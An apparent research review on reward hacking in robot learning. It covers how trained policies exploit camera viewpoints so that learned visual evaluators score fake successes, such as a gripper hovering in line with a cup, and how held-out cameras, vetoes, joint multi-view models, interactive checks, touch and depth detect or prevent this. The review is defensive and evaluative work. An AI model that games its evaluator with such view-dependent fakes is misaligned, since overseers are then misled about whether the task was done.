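Endler told Discover that trial and error was the simplest explanation for the gradient (*Male bowerbirds use forced perspective architecture to get more sex*). Males spend about 80% of their time at the bower moving objects, checking the view from the avenue and moving them again. That would be optimization from the evaluator's viewpoint, with the male standing in for the female.

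The later rebuilding experiment found no sign of trial and error, since the first few objects already fit the pattern. A male could still have learned the pattern by trial and error when he first built a court, then followed a simple rule about where objects of each size belong. His mating success doesn't seem to change the pattern much. *Males stick to their individual style for luring the ladies* (2012) reports that males keep their own style however successful they are, whereas a training algorithm would keep changing a policy that earned little reward. If mating success shapes the courts, it may do so mainly over generations.

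### Approaching along a line of sight

Dragonflies may exploit a viewpoint that moves. The review *Motion* describes how they use motion camouflage, disguising their approach by imitating the path of a stationary object. Mizutani, Chahl and Srinivasan reported this in dragonflies in 2003.

Let T be the target's position, F a fixed point, and P the pursuer's position. The pursuer stays camouflaged if

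P(t) = F + k(t) · (T(t) − F)

where k rises from 0 to 1 as it approaches. This keeps the pursuer on the straight line between the target and F, so the target always sees it in the same direction as F. Suppose F is at (0, 0), and the target flies from (4, 0) through (4, 1) to (4, 2), measured in meters. With k at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the pursuer is at (1, 0), (2, 0.5) and (3, 1.5). It never appears to move sideways against F, but its distance from the target falls from 3 meters to 1.1, so it looks nearly three times as large.

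The hovering gripper relies on the same geometry. The dragonfly's task is harder because its target moves, so the dragonfly must keep adjusting to stay on the line. A pursuer that can track a moving viewpoint can therefore exploit it. A second observer off to the side would see the dragonfly move.

A path that fits the formula doesn't prove that concealment is its purpose. If F is very far away, the line of sight keeps a constant direction, which is also an efficient way to intercept a moving target. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* describes an analysis of hundreds of prey captures in which several guidance strategies fit the paths equally well. The dragonflies seemed simply to align themselves with the prey's direction of flight and keep the prey within a cone of about 50 degrees overhead. To show that camouflage matters, researchers would need evidence that targets react later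 to a camouflaged approach than to an equally fast uncamouflaged one.

### Where the comparison fails

Text-to-3D generation most closely resembles robot training, because in both a learned model scores images and an algorithm changes the scene to raise the score. But the generator receives a gradient through the renderer and can put material anywhere, while a robot usually has to find good actions by trial and error and must obey physics. A generator should therefore find misleading shapes more easily than a robot finds misleading positions.

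Natural selection acts on inherited differences among animals, through survival and reproduction, rather than by following a policy gradient. A bowerbird's mating success may depend on sound and other parts of the display as well as the court. If females that misjudge males leave fewer offspring, selection can also change how females choose, whereas a frozen reward model can't change in this way.

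Kelley and Endler suggest that a male bowerbird's ability to maintain a consistent arrangement on his court may indicate his quality. If it does, a female that prefers an even-looking court may be choosing well, even if she misjudges the sizes of the stones.

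## How can view-dependent success be detected and prevented?

To check whether a trained robot's apparent success depends on the camera's viewpoint, an engineer can leave everything where the robot stopped, move the camera and score the scene again. A change of viewpoint similarly reveals that the stones in a bowerbird's court differ in size, which a bird standing beyond the court would see.

### Moving the camera after the robot stops

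Freeman's generic view term depends on how quickly an image changes with the viewpoint. A camera-shift test would measure how quickly the evaluator's score changes. Let R(s, θ) be the score for the final state s after the camera has swung by an angle θ around the target. The average drop for swings to either side is

D(θ) = R(s, 0) − ½ · [R(s, θ) + R(s, −θ)]

D should stay small for a real grasp and grow for a hovering gripper once the gap comes into view. The test has to use several angles of reasonable size rather than the derivative at θ = 0, because the score's slope there is zero if the score peaks at the training camera.

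The angle at which the score falls also indicates the size of the gap. If the gripper stopped a distance g short of the target along the viewing axis, the gripper and target will appear about g · sin θ apart when a distant camera swings around them by θ. If the evaluator accepts any apparent gap under 4 centimeters, a 20-centimeter gap becomes detectable at about 12 degrees, a 10-centimeter gap at 24 degrees, and a 5-centimeter gap only at 53 degrees, so a test limited to a few degrees would miss all three.

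The camera has to move around the target, because rotating it in place shifts the whole image without changing which objects block others from view.

In a simulator, the engineer can restore the recorded states and render them from the new position. Evaluators such as Robometer take several frames, so the engineer has to re-render the whole attempt. On a real robot, extra cameras can record each attempt as it happens.

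The policy shouldn't run again with the new camera, because that would measure how well it handles unfamiliar images, not whether its earlier successes depended on the view. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reran policies this way, with input from held-out cameras. On a task that required aligning headphones with a stand, the policies succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts after ordinary multi-view training and in 14 of 30 with the paper's method. *Recovering the View* (2026) comes closer to the right control, because it compares what a robot's moving camera shows with what a stationary camera would have shown at the same state of the scene.

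### When does a falling score mean something?

Learned scores change with the camera even when the robot acts correctly. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the camera by 8 degrees in simulated expert videos. ReWiND's rewards changed by 55%, those of two other earlier models by 41% and 45%, and those of the team's own model, DiTaR, by 28%. In another simulator, scoring the same attempts from a second camera changed ReWiND's rewards by 18.5% and DiTaR's by 3.2%. *MARVL* (2026) found that a raw vision-language reward fluctuated drastically when the camera switched every five steps along a correct trajectory.

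Li's experiments are the closest existing work to a camera-shift test, but they didn't use the final states of policies optimized against the reward. They also count any change in the score as a fault. That is reasonable when an expert has succeeded, but the score of a hovering gripper that only looks successful from some angles should fall sharply when the camera moves. A model that gave every scene the same score from every angle would look perfectly robust in such a test, but it wouldn't help detect false successes.

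To separate exploitation from ordinary drift, the test needs to compare the trained policy with both the initial policy, which shows how much moving the camera lowered the score before training, and a policy trained from the same start on the true reward. Some real successes are also hard to see from most angles. A peg fully inside a hole may be visible only from above, so even a policy that completes the task could score lower when the camera moves.

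A simpler test uses a held-out camera, whose images never enter the reward. Suppose the evaluator accepts 10% of the initial policy's attempts from the training camera and 8% from a held-out camera at a right angle to it. After training on the learned reward, it accepts 90% from the training camera and 40% from the held-out one. After training on the true reward, it accepts 85% and 80%. The gap between cameras has grown from 2 percentage points to 50 under the learned reward, but only to 5 under the true one. This would be strong evidence that the policy trained on the learned reward depends on its training view.

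Luo and colleagues compared these three kinds of policy from the same starting conditions in their study of wrong-object failures, so the design is practical. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for camera alignment, so that test is still a proposal.

An average could also hide rare fakes. If 1% of attempts are fakes and each loses 0.8 points when the camera moves, the mean drop is only 0.008. If ordinary drift has a standard deviation of 0.2 points between attempts, the standard error over 512 attempts is about 0.009, so the mean drop would be indistinguishable from noise. But each fake's drop would be four standard deviations larger than a typical attempt's. Sorting the attempts by drop and watching the ten with the largest drops would probably reveal all of the roughly five fakes.

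A held-out camera restores the independence between scene and viewpoint that Freeman's formula assumes, because the policy has not been rewarded for how it looks from there. This requires one more camera or some extra rendering. The protection weakens if engineers use the held-out score to pick the best of many checkpoints, since they are then also selecting for policies that only look successful from that camera. If the same evaluator scores both views, it will make some of the same mistakes from both, such as accepting the wrong drawer. In simulation, the record of which objects touched should settle doubtful cases.

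### Where should a second camera go?

A held-out camera detects view-dependent success without changing what the robot learns. Preventing it requires a reward that includes information the training camera lacks. In the Stanford FetchReach experiment, using a front and a side camera removed the corridor along the viewing axis. The angle between the cameras matters a lot.

Suppose each camera confines the gripper to a corridor 5 centimeters in radius around its viewing axis, and the two axes cross at the target at an angle α. In the plane that contains both axes, the corridors overlap in a diamond. Its farthest corners lie on the line that bisects α, at a distance from the target of

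5 cm / sin(α/2)

Round corridors of radius r overlap in a volume of 16r³ / (3 sin α). If success means stopping within r of the target, and the gripper is equally likely to stop anywhere in the overlap, it succeeds with probability (π/4) · sin α.

| Angle between cameras | Largest error along the bisector | Share of the overlap that counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 7 cm | 79% |
| 60° | 10 cm | 68% |
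| 30° | 19 cm | 39% |
| 10° | 57 cm | 14% |

When the cameras are 10 degrees apart, the overlap is more than a meter long, while the standard FetchReach task takes place in a cube 30 centimeters wide. Two cameras that close together would be little better than one. Putting them on opposite sides of the table doesn't help much either, because they share a viewing axis, although the cup would hide the gripper from one of them.

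Occlusion can fool an evaluator even with two well-placed cameras. If the evaluator assumes that a hidden target is behind the gripper, as the FetchReach prompt instructed, the gripper only has to cover the target in both images. For example, a ball-shaped gripper 8 centimeters wide, on the line midway between two distant cameras at right angles, can stop 1.7 centimeters short of a small button and still hide it from both. If the cameras are 10 degrees apart, the gripper can stop about 42 centimeters short.

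A robot might also push an object behind a box that blocks both views. More cameras make this harder, but no arrangement of outside cameras shows whether a peg has reached the bottom of its hole.

### Average or veto?

Averaging the scores from two cameras still rewards a policy for fooling one of them. If an aligned fake scores 1 from one camera and 0 from the other, its average is 0.5, far above the score of a plain failure. Choosing one camera at random for each attempt gives the same expected reward.

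How much harm this does depends on whether the policy can already do the task. The hypothetical policy described earlier starts with 2% real successes, 1% fakes and 97% plain failures. If it is optimized against a single camera view in which fakes get full marks, fakes end up as a third of all attempts. With the averaged score, they reach 3% at an optimization strength of 5 and fall to 0.3% at a strength of 10, because real successes come to make up nearly all attempts. If the policy instead starts with one real success in a million attempts, fakes make up 59% of attempts at a strength of 10, even with the averaged score.

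In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube, using the plain mean of a vision-language model's scores from six cameras as the reward. In one published frame, the six scores differed substantially even though the images showed the same moment. The best policy succeeded about 98% of the time by a geometric measure. That doesn't show that averaging is safe, because the reward wasn't purely visual. At the start of training, a rule used distance to determine whether the robot should be approaching, aligning or grasping, and the model scored only the current stage. A gripper hovering far in front of the cube would presumably have stayed in an early stage. When the team replaced the three stage descriptions with a single description of the goal, training failed even with all six cameras.

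Averaging across cameras can also be less accurate than using the best camera alone. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the original Robometer on 30 attempts to pick up a cube in *AnyviewMeter*. Its scores from the best single camera correlated with true progress at 0.788. Averaging that camera with the worst one lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five gave 0.501. Giving more weight to cameras with a clearer view doesn't reliably help. On a peg insertion task, it gave a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights.

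The alternative is to take the lowest score, so that an attempt counts as a success only if every camera scores it as one. The aligned fake then scores 0, the same as a plain failure, as long as at least one camera's view exposes it. But this rule also rejects more real successes. If each camera independently misses 10% of them, two cameras together reject 19% and six reject 47%, which is a serious loss for a robot that rarely succeeds and so has few rewards to learn from.

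*EVO-WAM* (2026) applies a strict veto of this kind when selecting videos for training robot policies. Any negative or uncertain check blocks acceptance, and unresolved cases stay out of the training set. A policy can still get past a veto through an error that every camera shares, or by hiding the evidence if the evaluator counts a hidden object in the policy's favor.

### Judging both images together

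Averaging and vetoes both start from a separate verdict on each image. An evaluator that processes the two images together can do better in principle, because the gripper's position in one image helps to interpret the other. Tu and colleagues built AnyviewMeter to do this. They were concerned with the kind of coincidence that makes a viewpoint accidental, such as when a cube resting on another cube looks much like one behind it.

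AnyviewMeter starts from Robometer and adds information about where each camera is. For every patch of an image, the model receives six numbers that describe the line from the camera through that patch. Three give the line's direction, d. The other three are m = c × d, where c is the camera's position. For two lines i and j, the quantity

dᵢ · mⱼ + mᵢ · dⱼ

is zero exactly when the lines meet or are parallel. If two lines at right angles miss each other by 20 centimeters, it has a size of 0.2 (in meters). A nonzero value therefore proves that two patches can't show the same point.

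A value of zero doesn't prove that they do. Suppose a gripper and a cup both lie on the first camera's viewing axis. The second camera's lines to the gripper and the cup both meet that axis, so both give zero. The two objects differ in where the lines meet the axis, at 80 centimeters from the first camera or at 100. Tu and colleagues note that the quantity doesn't estimate depth by itself, so the network has to learn to infer that distance.

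AnyviewMeter also changes how the network combines images. Robometer processes its input in order, and each part can draw only on what came before, so with two cameras, the first image can't use information from the second. AnyviewMeter lets images from the same instant use information from each other, but not from later images.

The team trained a separate model for each of four simulated tasks, using 420 recorded attempts per task and progress labels from the simulator. The table gives the average error on StackCube from familiar camera angles, with progress measured from 0 to 1.

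| Evaluator | Cameras | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Robometer | One | 0.284 |
| Original Robometer | Two, averaged | 0.287 |
| Robometer fine-tuned on the task | One | 0.140 |
| Robometer fine-tuned on the task | Two, averaged | 0.145 |
| AnyviewMeter | Two, processed jointly | 0.046 |

Fine-tuning halved the error before a second camera was used. Averaging in the second camera's scores did not reduce it further, but processing the views jointly cut it by another 68%. At unfamiliar angles, the error was 0.143 for averaged scores, 0.061 for a joint model that received only color images, and 0.045 for the full AnyviewMeter. About five sixths of the improvement therefore came from joint processing without any information about the cameras' positions.

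On a real robot with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, the gain was smaller. The mean error over three tasks was 0.081, compared with 0.103 for averaging. The robot recordings contained no failed attempts, and the team labeled progress by elapsed time.

Nobody has yet trained a policy on AnyviewMeter's scores. Its low average error is only weak evidence of how well that would work, because an average can hide large errors in particular cases, as Robometer's overall accuracy hid its poor performance on drawers.

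Joint processing aims to supply the missing depth, so that the evaluation no longer relies on the assumption that the viewpoint isn't accidental. It needs synchronized cameras with precisely known positions. An error of one degree in a camera's direction moves its line of sight by nearly 2 centimeters at a distance of one meter, and the team hasn't established how well the model tolerates such errors. Each task also needs its own labeled recordings and about 3.6 hours of training on one graphics card. A policy could still exploit hidden contact or any error the model makes when processing both images.

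With a second camera, a faked success no longer looks identical to a real one, so VICE, which uses the policy's own images as negatives, could learn to tell them apart. Neither this method nor viewpoint adversarial training can replace the second view.

### What multi-view rewards have achieved in training

*Robo-Dopamine* trained policies on a reward model that takes several views. In its test of whether the model could judge task completion, a third of the attempts were partial successes, near misses that single-view models tend to get wrong. Adding views raised the number of correct verdicts out of 60 from 50 to 56 for stacking blocks, from 50 to 54 for folding a shirt and from 51 to 57 for clearing a desk.

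Policies trained with the full system reached an average success rate of 95.2% on eight real tasks, compared with 68.0% for an earlier method with a sparse reward. A person helped during training, and one demonstration adapted the reward model to each task. The ablation experiments removed other parts of the system but not the extra cameras, so they don't show how much the cameras contributed to the 95.2%. The developers use "multi-perspective" fusion to mean combining estimates measured from the previous moment, the start and the goal, not combining camera angles.

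Robo-Dopamine has two safeguards against reward hacking, and neither is aimed at coincidences. One is a reward of the form

r = r_gold + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the estimated progress before (s) and after (s′) each step. The developers prove that the Φ terms don't change which policy is best. But r_gold, the reward for finishing, comes from the same model, which declares the task complete when Φ reaches 0.95. If a hovering gripper gets to 0.95, the best policy under this reward can still be one that hovers.

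The other, optional safeguard compares progress measured forward from the start with progress measured backward from the goal, and gives less weight to estimates that disagree. This should catch strange scenes that confuse the model, but a fake that looks just like the goal would probably get a high estimate both ways.

*MVR* (2026) also trained simulated robots with videos from several viewpoints, on nine humanoid tasks and ten manipulation tasks, and had the best average rank among the methods it compared. Its policies received the ordinary task reward as well, and the influence of the visual reward shrank as the behavior came to match the desired motion. This limits how much a policy could gain from behavior that only looks correct on camera, but the method requires a task reward.

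Google DeepMind has built multi-view success detection into its general models for robots. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a model that combines feeds from several cameras, such as one overhead and one on the wrist, to decide, for example, whether a blue pen is in its holder. Graesser and Xu give separate success-detection scores for one view and for several, but they warn that the two tests contain different examples. The scores therefore don't measure how much a second camera helps.

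Its successor works on continuous video instead of still images, so it can catch spills, slips and misalignments as they happen. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and identified the moment of a critical event with 91.3% accuracy. These tests measure how well the model follows recorded tasks. Neither announcement reports training a policy on its model's success judgments and then checking for false positives. When the task is only to touch something, even a long video from one fixed camera can be as ambiguous as its last frame.

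### Evaluators that act

People often check their work by touching it, such as by tugging at a door to see whether it is locked. Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022), in *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, had robots learn such checks for themselves, called interactive reward functions, and used the results as rewards.

The method starts by using VICE to train a task policy on the output of an ordinary classifier. This policy produces many failures that look like successes. The robot then receives these failures along with physical examples of real success, such as locked doors, and learns a checking policy whose actions make the two look different. Next, the task policy trains again. After each attempt, the checking policy acts, and the reward includes the classifier's output for the result, D(o*), with a weight of 1,000.

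The robot learned sensible checks. It pulled on the door, poked the bottom block of a tower and gently tried to unscrew a screw. The table shows how often the task policies succeeded.

| Reward | Locking a door (simulated) | Stacking blocks (simulated) | Tightening a screw (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive classifier (VICE) | 3% | 31% | 2% |
| Interactive check | 64% | 85% | 82% |
| Interactive check, repeated in use | 96% | 88% | 99% |
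| True state | 71% | 96% | 87% |

Policies that kept using the check after training could try again when it failed, which let two of them beat the policies trained on the true state.

For a gripper in front of a cup, a suitable check would be to close the fingers and lift. After the lift, a real grasp looks different from a fake one, even if the two looked identical before, so the evaluator can again judge the outcome by its appearance.

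The method requires physical examples of success and time to test every attempt. The screw task needed one example and the door task 110, but the block task needed 7,000, partly because towers often fell over during the test. The method also helps little where the passive classifier already works.

A policy could still exploit a check that isn't thorough enough, for example by jamming a door instead of locking it. The checking policy is trained on the initial task policy's failures and then stays fixed, so it may not have learned to expose the kinds of failure that appear later. The last step also relies on a classifier that uses a single observation. If that observation were an image, a coincidence of viewpoint could make a failure look like a success. Huang's experiments don't test that risk because the robots received measurements such as joint and valve angles instead of camera images.

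Recent systems use active checks mostly while a robot is working. *CLOSER* (2026) lets a navigating robot move closer to a possible target before deciding whether it is the right one. In a test with a four-legged robot, stacked blocks hid the target at first, and the robot decided only after walking around them. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), a vision-language model checks whether the current view is good enough to answer a question. If it isn't, the robot moves in a direction the model suggests, up to a fixed number of times.

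These rules can miss accidental viewpoints because they call for another view only when the current one seems inadequate. An image of a gripper overlapping a cup may seem clear even when the gripper is not holding the cup. To guard against such coincidences, a robot would have to check a second view before accepting any success, even one that seems certain.

*LEAF* (2026) gives a robot agent written instructions to try a small reversible test, such as lifting an object partway, before any action it can't easily undo. The agent is also told to observe again after every release and check each condition of the task before reporting success. Because the same agent does the work and judges it, these checks depend on it following the instructions. Moving a camera to get a better view also doesn't complete the task. In *Recovering the View*, one policy restored nearly as much visibility as the best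 method but succeeded in only 4% of attempts in one test setting.

### Touch, force and depth

A touch sensor measures contact directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from overlap in an image. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) describes a simple version for a robot that picks up objects. The system records a pick as a failure if a sensor that measures the gripper's width detects nothing between the fingers, even when the software reports success. If the sensor detects something, a wrist camera checks that it is the right object. The sensor is cheap and would prevent a hovering gripper from counting as a grasp, but by itself it would accept any object of a plausible width.

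Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) went further in *TaRL* and learned a reward from touch. Sensors on both gripper fingers record how their surfaces deform, and a network estimates progress from the sequence of deformations. On a successful attempt to assemble gears, ReWiND's visual reward rose quickly but stopped rising as soon as the gripper reached the object, while the touch reward kept rising until the task was done. If a reward levels off once the gripper appears to touch the object, a policy gains nothing by going on to grasp it.

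On a real robot, adding the touch reward raised success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. It raised success by 45 points at picking up a peg and by 10 points at inserting it. The robot learned from a fixed set of 180 recordings per task, and a person had labeled every outcome. The policy therefore could not try new behavior against the touch reward, and it also had correct labels to learn from. The experiment shows that touch helps learning, but it does not test whether a policy would find ways to fool the touch reward.

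Wu's team divides each sequence of tactile readings by its largest value, so the reward model responds to the pattern of contact and not its strength, and it might reward a feeble grip as if it were firm. Touch also gives little information about which object the robot is holding. After training on boxes, the model also worked on cans, which is useful but suggests that a robot could earn the reward with the wrong object. Adding vision should help with that, and combining the two sped up learning in simulation. Each new task needs its own recordings and model.

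Sensors also add maintenance. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that touch input could help policies at least as much as a wrist camera on tasks that depend on contact, but that readings from low-cost pads shifted after replacement. A frozen reward model might misinterpret the readings from a new pad.

Force measurements can expose a different kind of false success. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), a simulated robot had to push an object to a target. Without force or touch sensing, it sometimes shoved the object hard enough to slide or roll there. A reward that included touch greatly reduced this. Both behaviors put the object in the right place, so a picture of the result wouldn't have shown the difference.

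Depth is the most direct remedy when the gripper lies on the camera's viewing axis. A robot can usually calculate its gripper's position from its joint angles. *RoboVerify* (2026) gives a robot agent the position of the gripper's pads from measured robot poses. The reward then needs only the cup's position to compute the distance between the cup and the gripper. This is safer than giving a depth map to a vision-language model, since *Seeing Isn't Knowing* found that such models may not use it properly.

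The arithmetic needs an accurately calibrated camera, and many depth sensors have trouble with glass and shiny metal. A depth camera also measures only the nearest surface along each line of sight, so once the gripper completely covers the cup, the camera measures the distance to the gripper instead. The system then has to rely on the cup's last visible position, and a policy could exploit that by knocking the cup away while the gripper hides it.
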